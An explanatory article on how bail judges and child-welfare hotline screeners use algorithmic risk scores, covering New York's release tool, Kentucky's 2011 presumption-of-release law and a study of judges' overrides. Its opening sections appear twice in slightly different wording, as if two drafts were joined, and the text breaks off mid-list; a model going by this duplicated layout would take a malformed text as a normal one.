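# How judges and child-welfare call screeners respond to algorithmic risk scores

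## What the scores tell a judge or call screener, and what was expected of them

A risk score is a number that ranks a person or family by the estimated chance of a specific future event. Many courts in the United States give risk scores to judges deciding what happens to a defendant between arrest and trial. The event is usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Some child-protection agencies give risk scores to the staff who answer abuse and neglect hotlines. For them, the event is typically a child's later removal from home. The judge or call screener still makes the decision and may disregard the score.

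Pretrial risk tools are older than machine learning. New York City had one in the 1960s, as part of the Vera Institute of Justice's Manhattan Bail Project. According to *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021), more than 66 million people lived in places that used one of these tools, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

### The two decisions

A bail judge sees a defendant within a day or two of arrest, often for only a few minutes, and decides only whether and how to release the defendant before trial. The judge can order release on recognizance (a promise to return, with no payment), attach conditions such as a location monitor, set money bail (a sum the defendant must pay or pledge to get out), or refuse release. Under the law, judges generally consider the chance that the defendant will skip court and the danger to the public. New York's law names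 only the chance of skipping court as the risk to weigh.

A hotline worker, or call screener, handles referrals, which are reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. The screener either screens a referral in, sending it for investigation, or screens it out, closing it without investigation. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, work from the call itself, which may be vague, and from county records on the children and adults involved, which run to hundreds of data elements. Hardly anyone can use that many systematically on every call, so the county introduced a score to condense them.

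Some tools are points tables. The NYC Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) lists eight factors that analysts found best predicted whether someone returned to court in 1.6 million past cases, and staff add up the points. The PSA works similarly, using age and criminal history, and other jurisdictions, including Kentucky, sort the total into low, moderate and high risk. Other tools are statistical models run on linked government records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County has used since 2016, gives a ventile score, a number from 1 to 20 in which each step holds about a twentieth of past cases, ranked by predicted risk.

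Researchers commonly measure the accuracy of these tools by the AUC, or area under the curve. Given a pair of defendants, one who went on to miss court and one who did not, the AUC is the chance that the tool ranks the first as riskier. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks the wrong defendant as riskier in three out of ten such pairs.

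### Prediction, recommendation and the price of disagreeing

To turn a score of 14 out of 20 into a recommendation, someone has to choose a cutoff and attach an action to each side of it. Where the cutoff goes depends on how many missed court dates that person would accept to spare a given number of people a stay in jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) distinguishes the prediction, which is a statistical estimate, from the recommendation, which is a policy choice based on it, so the same prediction is compatible with many different recommendations.

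New York City's tool makes one of three recommendations, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), a research group at John Jay College: release on recognizance, "consider all options", or not recommended for release on recognizance. The version in use until 2019 recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of white defendants. Its replacement recommended release for 83.9% and 83.5%, respectively. Some of the increase reflects a better model. But defendants had not suddenly become twice as reliable, and I would guess that most of the increase reflects where the city government chose to put the new threshold.

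## What the scores tell a judge or call screener, and what was expected of them

A risk score is a number that ranks a person or family by the estimated chance of a specific future event. Many courts in the United States give risk scores to judges deciding what happens to a defendant between arrest and trial. These scores usually estimate the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest. Some child-protection agencies give scores to call screeners, the staff who answer abuse and neglect hotlines. Those scores typically estimate the chance that a child will later be removed from home. The judge or screener still makes the decision and may disregard the score.

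Pretrial risk tools are older than machine learning. New York City had one in the 1960s, as part of the Vera Institute of Justice's Manhattan Bail Project. More than 66 million people live in places that use one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021).

### The two decisions

A bail judge sees a defendant within a day or two of arrest, often for only a few minutes, and decides whether to release them before guilt is decided. The judge can release the defendant on recognizance (a promise to return, with no payment), attach conditions such as a location monitor, set money bail (a sum the defendant must pay or pledge to get out), or refuse release. The law generally requires the judge to consider the risk that the defendant will skip court and the danger to the public. New York's law focuses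 on the risk of skipping court.

Hotline workers, or call screeners, handle referrals, which are reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. They either screen a referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have the call itself, which may be vague, and the county's records on the children and adults involved, which run to hundreds of data elements. Hardly anyone could use all of this information systematically on every call, so the county introduced a score to condense it.

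Some tools are points tables. The NYC Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) lists eight factors that analysts found to be the best predictors of whether someone returns to court, based on 1.6 million past cases. Each factor carries points, which are added to give the score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) works similarly, using age and criminal history, and some jurisdictions, including Kentucky, sort the total into low, moderate and high risk. Other tools are statistical models run by computer on linked government records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County has used since 2016, gives a ventile score, a number from 1 to 20 in which each step holds about a twentieth of past cases, ranked by predicted risk.

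The pretrial tools predict only moderately well. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court as riskier than one who did not. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks three in ten such pairs of defendants in the wrong order.

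### Prediction, recommendation and the price of disagreeing

A risk score, such as 14 out of 20, is a statistical estimate. To turn it into a recommendation, someone has to choose a cutoff and attach an action to each side of it. The cutoff depends on how many missed court dates they would accept to keep a given number of people out of jail. A recommendation is therefore a policy choice, and many different recommendations can fit the same prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) builds on this distinction between prediction and recommendation.

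New York City's tool makes one of three recommendations, which the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), a research group at John Jay College, lists as release on recognizance, "consider all options", and not recommended for release on recognizance. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the version in use until 2019 recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of white defendants. Its replacement recommended release for 83.9% and 83.5%, respectively. Some of the increase reflects a better model, but defendants had not suddenly become twice as reliable, so much of it probably reflects where the city government chose to put the new threshold.

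A recommendation can also influence a judge who learns nothing new from it. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime. With no recommendation, the judge takes the blame. If the recommendation was to release, some of the blame shifts to whoever wrote the policy. If it was to detain, the judge takes more blame than with no recommendation. Albright treats this as a change in the consequences of a visible mistake for the judge, separate from any change in what the judge believes about the defendant. The idea could be tested in Kentucky because judges there had the scores before the state attached recommendations to them.

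An override, meaning a decision that departs from the recommendation, can take extra effort. In Allegheny County, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to screen out certain high-scoring referrals, while a New York judge needs nobody's approval to depart from the recommendation. According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural science firm, the assessment from the city's earlier tool was a sheet of paper in the packet that judges and lawyers had at the hearing. A judge could choose not to read it. So when a study finds that people "followed the algorithm", they may have been responding to the estimate, to the advice, or to the effort of going against it.

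### How researchers measure a response

Alignment is how closely decisions correlate with the score. If screeners investigate a fifth of the referrals that score 3 and four-fifths of those that score 18, their decisions align with the score. Decisions can align this way even before anyone has seen a score, since experienced screeners presumably pick out many of the high-scoring families unaided.

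The override rate is the share of decisions that depart from the recommendation. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023, and the tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of them. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) gives the results for felonies: judges followed that recommendation about half the time when the charge was nonviolent and less than a third of the time when it was violent. (The Data Collaborative's word for this is alignment, but it is really the override rate turned upside down.)

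A judge's agreement with the recommendation is weak evidence that it influenced the decision, because a judge who ignored the sheet and released every defendant on recognizance would still match the recommendation in at least 88% of cases.

To measure a tool's influence, researchers compare decisions made before and after its introduction, but other things change during the same period. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) dates New York's new tool to November 2019. The state's bail law changed two months later, and the pandemic followed in the spring. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the tool's effects with those of the new law and the pandemic.

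The outcomes people care about most are missed court dates, new arrests and injured children. These are also the hardest to measure, because the judge's or screener's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and jails 30, and police rearrest 14 of the 70. Nobody knows how many of the 30 would have been rearrested if they had been released. Now suppose a tool would also release 70, but would jail ten people whom the judge released and release ten whom the judge jailed. If police rearrested five of the first ten, the tool would have prevented those five arrests and left nine. The records don't show how many of the second ten would have been rearrested, so the tool's total could be anywhere from nine to 19. It would be ten if one of them had been rearrested, which is better than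 the judge's 14, but 15 if six had been, which is worse.

It isn't safe to assume that the jailed ten would have behaved like released people with the same scores, because the judge may have jailed them for something that is not in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the people with known outcomes are not a random sample of everyone who came before the court. Similarly, when a hotline screener closes a referral, no investigator finds out what an investigation would have turned up.

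Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others, which makes it possible to compare an algorithm's choices with a strict judge's. Suppose a lenient judge releases 85 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70 of a similar 100. If the algorithm jailed the 15 it ranked as riskiest among the lenient judge's 85, the remaining 70 would all have known outcomes, and their arrests could be compared with those of the strict judge's 70. The method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did, because no one knows what the 15 defendants that judge jailed would have done if released.

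The other way is to randomize the tool, so that a coin flip decides whether the judge sees the score in a given case. The two sets of cases are then alike on average in everything else, so any difference in decisions (or in total arrests) is caused by the tool. Such a trial still can't show what any particular jailed defendant would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes this difficulty mainly to the fact that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system people hope to improve.

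### Why following a score is not the same as deciding well

Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a tool even though available information shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide this into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false flag. A screener who closes a referral because the score is low, although the caller has described a serious injury, makes an error of omission. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is discounting a tool, typically after seeing it err, even where it predicts better than people do.

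It was not obvious whether to expect automation bias or aversion from judges and screeners. Research on automation bias comes mostly from cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where someone could in principle check the right answer. Aversion appears in forecasting, where even the best predictor is often wrong and its users see its mistakes. Bail and hotline screening are forecasting tasks, which points to aversion. But both jobs also involve a lot of time pressure and complexity, which push people towards relying on the machine.

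Both terms can mislead if one assumes that the tool is right. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that an algorithm has a "longer" dataset than a judge because it draws on far more past cases, while the judge has a "wider" one because it includes details missing from the algorithm's data. When the two disagree, the judge may have seen something that would have changed the algorithm's estimate too, or may have seen the same thing and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In the second case, the algorithm was right with less information. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term "override problem" for the difficulty of telling these cases apart, and regard it as unsolved.

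Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 cases from bail hearings before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They identified the decisions that no good simple model of the magistrate could reproduce, then checked the hearing records for a sample of them. Every decision in the sample was explained by a data error, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. So magistrates do have and use information beyond the dataset, but the study does not show that they use it well.

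A score may also leave out part of what the decision is for. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the resulting error omitted payoff bias. It is worst in sentencing, where a judge also weighs remorse, culpability and what the offender deserves, none of which a recidivism score covers. Scores fit bail decisions better because the law narrows the question to roughly what the tool predicts. Hotline screening falls somewhere in between. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a screener must also consider what the caller said, whether there was a recent investigation, and what resources the agency has. A screener can trust a score completely as an estimate of long-run risk and still have good reason to close the referral. Whether an override rate of 30% is good or bad therefore depends on which cases were overridden.

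### The New York City forecast

The case for risk scores started from the inconsistency of unaided decisions, since a formula at least gives the same answer when the inputs are the same. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth, although their caseloads were similar. Manchanda and colleagues found that different magistrates in Harris County made the same ruling on similar cases only about 55% of the time, while the same magistrate did so 76% of the time.

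The best-known estimate of what courts stood to gain comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to predict failure to appear in court. The algorithm, gradient boosted trees, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. To address selective labels, they compared lenient and strict judges, as described above. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, they ran the simulation several times, with different assumptions about how much the judges knew that was not in the data.

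Kleinberg and colleagues then used the algorithm to choose whom to release. Crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, fell by up to 24.7% when the jailing rate stayed at the judges' level, and jailing fell by up to 41.9% when the crime rate stayed the same. As far as they could tell, these gains did not come at the expense of other things judges might care about. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

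The gains came from changing which defendants were jailed. The extra people whom strict judges jailed, compared with lenient ones, came from all over the risk distribution rather than being the next riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk defendants with a minor charge and kept low-risk defendants with a serious one in jail.

In 2024, Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the same New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve, and reached more cautious conclusions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, and that an algorithm would do better than judges where those mistakes occur. Whether the algorithm should take over all the decisions depended on which errors one considers worse.

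The larger difference between the simulation and a courtroom is that nobody in the simulation overrides the algorithm, so its ranking of defendants determines every decision. Albright observes that researchers often compare human decisions made without an algorithm to decisions made by an algorithm alone, and that courts rarely face that choice. The projected gains are for a system that no court was proposing to adopt. They are not strictly a ceiling, because judges who overrode only the algorithm's mistakes would do better.

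Policymakers still heard about the forecast. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, presented the 2017 working paper to a broad audience in a digest titled *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Critics made predictions too. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt wrote in 2015 that risk tools would "unquestionably aggravate" the racial imbalance in prisons. Both forecasts depend on judges acting on the scores.

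New York soon provided a first check when the city adopted a release-assessment tool in 2019. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research centre with which Ludwig and Mullainathan were involved, helped to build it. According to the NYC Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment* page, the tool would "greatly increase" the share of people recommended for release, and that share rose to about 84%. The tool recommended release at nearly identical rates for Black and white defendants, but judges released 69.4% of Black defendants and 72.0% of white defendants in 2019–20, a gap of 2.6 percentage points.

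## Kentucky: judges told to presume release for lower scores

House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, told Kentucky judges how to use a risk score that many of them already had. The legislature passed it to reverse a decade of growth in the state's jail and prison population, which was straining the budget. Kentucky is a good place to study such a law because one agency, Pretrial Services, handles bail information for all 120 counties.

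### What the law asked of judges

Kentucky judges usually make bail decisions over the phone. A pretrial officer interviews the defendant in jail, calculates the risk score and calls a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge decides in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. Albright listened to eight of these calls, which were on the agency's website in 2019. The officer gave the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and an account of the incident from the police report.

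Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who can't raise bail can't pay a bondsman to post it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Until June 2011, the officer and the judge did not have to discuss a defendant's risk level. House Bill 463 required them to and added a presumption of release. Under *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, a court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant on recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which the defendant pays only if they don't appear. Moderate-risk defendants get the same kind of release, but the judge must consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. The law made no recommendation for high-risk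 defendants.

Judges could easily avoid the presumption, even though the law used the word "shall". The 2011 section referred to risks such as flight and danger to others but did not mention a score, so a judge could presumably decide that a defendant with a moderate score was a serious flight risk and that the presumption did not apply. According to Albright, a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". By 2014, the Kentucky Revised Statutes required courts to consider the risk assessment when judging flight risk and danger.

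Defendants in jail earned a credit of $100 a day towards their bail. The section required a judge who refused to release someone on that credit to explain why in a written order, so refusing the credit took more paperwork than overriding the presumption.

### The points table

The score came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist that Pretrial Services built by fitting a regression model to its own past cases. The version below was in use from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013.

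| Question | Points if yes | Points if no |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months? | 0 | 2 |
| Verified means of support? | 0 | 1 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 |
| Another case pending at the time of the new charge? | 7 | 0 |
| Active warrant for a missed court date, or an earlier missed date for a felony or misdemeanour? | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier missed court date for a criminal traffic violation? | 1 | 0 |
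| Prior misdemeanour convictions? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior felony convictions? | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent crime convictions? | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 |

A total of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. The officer told the judge the level but not the total.

Suppose police in Lexington arrest a woman for a minor assault. She moved to the area eight months ago (2 points) and has a job, which the officer confirms (0). She has a pending theft case (7), an old misdemeanour conviction (2) and a missed court date from that earlier case (2). Her total is 13, so the judge hears "moderate", and the law presumes that she will be released without paying. If the officer had been unable to confirm her job, she would have scored 14, and the judge would have heard "high", with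 no recommendation. Without the pending theft case, she would have scored 6, which is still "moderate".

About 90% of cases fell in the low or moderate groups. Before the law, judges granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation that matched judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature set the cutoff at 14, which called for far more releases than judges had been granting.

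### How far judges went along

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first major study of the reform, used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions and their outcomes before and after the law. Two of these outcomes need to be kept separate: whether the judge required money and whether the defendant got out before trial.

The Intercept (2020), citing Stevenson's study, reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, and by more among low- and moderate-risk defendants. But the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out before trial rose much less, from 63% to 67%, according to a later brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). Many of the defendants newly released without money bail would probably have paid bail and gone home anyway, so the law spared them the payment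 but not time in jail.

Stevenson and Doleac also calculate what would have happened if judges had followed the presumption every time. The release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 points, to 100%. The actual rise of four points was about a ninth of that. (The calculation assumes that nothing else, such as a hold from another court, would have kept anyone in jail.)

Within a couple of years, this small gain had disappeared, and the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants getting out before trial was lower than before the reform. The change in bail-setting lasted longer, but by the start of 2016 more than half of the increase in release without money bail was gone. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways". Kentucky also replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013, so the later figures come from a different tool, and the switch may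 explain some of the decline.

Stevenson found that missed court dates and new arrests before trial increased after the law. This doesn't refute the New York forecast, because Kentucky's law pushed judges to release more people but left them to choose whom. People in jail can't miss court, so releasing more of them will usually add some missed dates, even if the score ranks defendants well. The increase shows that the extra releases did some harm, but not that the scores were wrong about who was risky.

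Judges differed widely in how often they followed the presumption. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overrode the presumption nearly two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did.

Stevenson and Doleac think elections explain much of the resistance, because Kentucky judges have to win votes to keep their jobs. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a judge jails someone who would have been harmless. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell steeply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and two successive governors supported reform. This difference in how judges are chosen is a plausible explanation, but New Jersey's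 reform was much broader than a presumption attached to a score, so the comparison can't show how much elections mattered.

### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, while Albright sought to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Officers were already calculating risk levels when the recommendation took effect, and the formula stayed the same from March 2011 until mid-2013.

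Albright looked at the first bail decision in each of about 131,000 cases from that period. House Bill 463 also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which would have changed the mix of people reaching a judge, so she left out the affected offences.

Her simplest comparison is between defendants who scored below 14, for whom judges received a new recommendation in June 2011, and high-risk defendants, who scored 14 or more and for whom they did not. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the first group, from 31%, an increase of roughly half. There was no similar rise in the high-risk group. If judges had simply become more lenient that summer, perhaps because the jails were full, release should have risen in that group too.

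But low-risk and high-risk defendants differ in many ways, and something else might have affected only one group. So Albright also compared defendants whose scores were just above or just below the cutoff, like the woman in Lexington with and without a confirmed job.

1. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above it. The recommendation is only one possible reason. The judge also hears "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the line are more likely to have a felony conviction.
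2. Before the law, those other two differences already existed, but there was no recommendation. The gap then was 6.5 points.
3. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got release without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

The law also made the risk level a required part of the call, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. In that case, part of the 6.2 points would be an effect of the prediction.

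Albright estimated how often this happened by using the other line in the table, between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. Crossing that line changed the rate of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The first number is 80% of the second, so she infers that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases.

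In the remaining 20% of cases, the label might have been new. Albright calculates that being called "moderate" instead of "high" could have an effect of at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8). Subtracting a fifth of that, 1.6 points, from 6.2 leaves 4.6, so the recommendation's own effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This range is the source of her April 2025 estimate that recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

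Earlier versions of Albright's paper gave higher figures. The November 2024 abstract gave an increase of 40%, and McKay, working from a September 2024 draft, reported 50% for defendants just below the line. The newer range accounts for judges who had not been using the risk level.

Even the newer range understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated from the central estimates and leaves out the statistical error around each one. The gaps measured before the law are also imprecise, because the data for the period before it cover less than three months.

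The range also depends heavily on the 80% figure. Stevenson and Doleac say that Kentucky's tools had long been available before 2011 but "were not consistently used". If judges had been using risk levels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would put the bottom of the range at about zero. The label could then have an effect of up to 13 points, and half of that would be enough to account for the whole 6.2.

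Albright's other check avoids this problem and is probably the more convincing of the two. She looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had a score of zero. They had no criminal record, missed court dates or pending case, so judges could hardly have learned anything from the label "low". Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

Albright's large effect and Stevenson's disappointing one are compatible. A 15-point increase from 31% brings the rate to about 46%, which means judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of cases. Albright's data also end in June 2013, so they can't show whether the effect lasted.

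### Did the recommendation give judges cover?

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the damage a visible mistake would do to the judge's reputation. In her model, a judge compares the reputational damage expected from release with that expected from money bail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or being arrested again if released, and the judge counts either outcome as a loss of 10. The expected loss from release is 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3, so its expected loss is 1.5. The judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the defendant misses court or is arrested again, the judge can point to the law, so the loss falls from 10 to 7. The expected loss from release is now 1.4, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the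 defendant's risk hasn't changed.

The alternative theory in Albright's paper is that recommendations affect judges' decisions only by giving them information. If so, the new recommendations should not have changed decisions, because a judge who already knows that a defendant is low risk learns nothing from a recommendation that applies to everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendations did change decisions, which is good evidence against the theory, at least if judges had been using the risk levels.

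But a judge might follow a recommendation for other reasons, most obviously because it was the law. The statute used the word "shall", and some judges may have thought they ought to obey it, whether or not anyone would blame them for a bad outcome. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, though a very short one was enough.

The recommendation may have given judges some information about risk. Albright points out that the levels only rank defendants, so a judge who hears "moderate" doesn't know how likely the defendant is to miss a court date. A judge who learned that the legislature wanted moderate-risk defendants released might infer that "moderate" was safer than it sounded. This would not explain the change for people with a score of zero, but it could explain some of the change near the cutoff.

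The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. In New York City, judges reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed someone, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. These cases show that people bring up recommendations when they argue about who was at fault, but not that Kentucky's judges had this in mind.

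A better test would use the timing of judges' elections, since Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges give harsher sentences as an election approaches. If recommendations work by protecting judges from blame, they should matter most to judges about to face voters, and in cases that would make the news if they went wrong. Albright does not report a test of either prediction.

The erosion that Stevenson found also fits poorly with this explanation. The presumption stayed in the statute, so judges could still have pointed to it in 2016. Perhaps it offered less protection once the reform was no longer new. But it seems at least as likely that judges tried to comply with a new law and then returned to their old habits, especially since overriding the presumption was so easy. The evidence for Albright's claim that recommendations have an effect of their own is much stronger than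 the evidence for her explanation of that effect.

### Race and place

White defendants gained more from the law than Black defendants did. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, traced this to two causes. Judges in counties with a larger share of white defendants, which in Kentucky are mostly rural, responded more strongly to the presumption of release. The same judge was also more likely to override the presumption for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar moderate-risk white defendant.

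The first cause can produce a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a rural county has 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants, and a city has 50 of each. Before the law, judges in both places release 30% of defendants without money bail. After the law, the rural judges release 60% and the city judges release 40%, with no difference by race in either place. The combined rate is then 53% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants.

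Stevenson's results also suggest that location mattered. She found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she accounted for regional differences in trends. This is compatible with Albright's finding, since detention depends on whether defendants can pay bail as well as on whether judges require it.

The second, more troubling cause is that judges reportedly interpreted the label "moderate" differently depending on the defendant's race. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* quotes Stevenson as saying that judges took it to mean low risk when the defendant was white, and as a sign of higher risk when the defendant was Black. (The article credits Stevenson with the study, but it was Albright's.) If judges did this, even a tool with no racial bias could have widened the gap.

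Judges could do this over the phone, without seeing the defendant, because the forms available to them in those years stated the defendant's race, and a name and a county can also suggest it. Kentucky has since removed race from the forms.

Albright's comparison can only adjust for what is in the court records. Judges also heard the police account of each incident, and these accounts might have differed between Black and white defendants in ways the charge doesn't reflect. Even if these differences explained the gap, the accounts themselves might be biased.

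### Kentucky's rules now

Kentucky still uses the PSA, according to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026). Under the current Kentucky Revised Statutes, courts must consider the pretrial risk assessment and must still presume release for low- and moderate-risk defendants. When an officer calls a judge about bail, the judge gets the police citation, the defendant's criminal history, and a report with the risk scores and a recommendation.

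Money bail has remained common. *Disparate Justice*, a report the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy published after the reform, found that nearly 60% of the state's cases were subject to it.

The biggest change is that many cases no longer reach a judge at this stage. Under a Kentucky Supreme Court protocol, pretrial officers release low- and moderate-risk defendants charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy says the programme began in 2015 and became mandatory for most misdemeanours in 2017. It was optional for many low-level felonies but wasn't used for them until April 2020, when a temporary pandemic order made release compulsory for some.

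In the cases it covers, the protocol prevents judges from overriding the score, as they often did after 2011. Judges now see a harder set of cases than they did then, because many of the easiest ones no longer reach them. A high override rate in Kentucky today would therefore not necessarily mean that judges had become more resistant to the score.

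## Whether bail judges' overrides were better than the algorithm

An override rate shows how often judges disagree with a tool, but not who was right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether 62 bail judges in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. About 90% of the judges did worse, and about 10% did better. The working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), has the same main results and gives the details.

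### The court and its tool

The city has had a pretrial tool since the mid-2000s. The study covers the version that judges used from October 2016 to March 2020, in 37,855 cases. The tool adds up points for age, criminal history, the current charges, and whether the defendant was already on probation, parole or pretrial release. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Defendants who score 6 for new arrests always get a recommendation of detention, and they made up about 16% of cases. Everyone else gets a recommendation of release, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

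The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. It also includes details the tool ignores, such as the defendant's race, address and phone number, and a fuller description of the charges. A pretrial officer can note aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness, and can recommend an override. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing. The hearing lasts less than five minutes, and the defendant appears by video from jail.

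Judges could override the tool for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those whom it recommended releasing. The tool recommended release much more often, so harsh overrides outnumbered lenient ones, by 3,784 to 3,142. Its recommendations had some influence, since release rates dropped by about 14 percentage points at the score where the tool switched from recommending release to recommending detention.

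These figures classify defendants by whether they got out rather than by what the judge ordered, so those who paid money bail count as released and those who couldn't pay count as detained. Of the defendants released against a detention recommendation, 82% were released on money bail. In some of these "lenient overrides", the judge may therefore have set bail expecting that the defendant couldn't pay it.

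### Comparing judges at the same release rate

A judge might override the algorithm because they want more or fewer people in jail, or because they disagree about who is risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests the judge's skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make if it released the same share of defendants. They compare rates of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

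Suppose three judges each see 1,000 similar defendants and release 800. The judges below are invented, but the rows for the algorithm and the lottery use the study's estimates.

| Who picks the 800 | Released defendants who miss court or are rearrested |
|---|---|
| Judge A | 96 |
| The algorithm (the 800 lowest scores) | 104 |
| Judge B | 112 |
| A lottery | 118 |
| Judge C | 128 |

Judge A has useful information that the algorithm lacks. Judge B's overrides lead to worse results than following the algorithm, though B still does better than choosing defendants at random. Judge C would do better to ignore the reports and choose at random.

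The judges' numbers come straight from court records. The algorithm's number can't, because its 800 would include people whom the judges jailed (the selective labels problem). Angelova and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. They take only the defendants whom the algorithm would release at this rate. The court staffs its shifts on a rotating basis, so judges see similar defendants once the time of the shift is accounted for.
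2. For each judge, they calculate what share of this low-scoring group the judge released, and how many of those released went on to commit misconduct.
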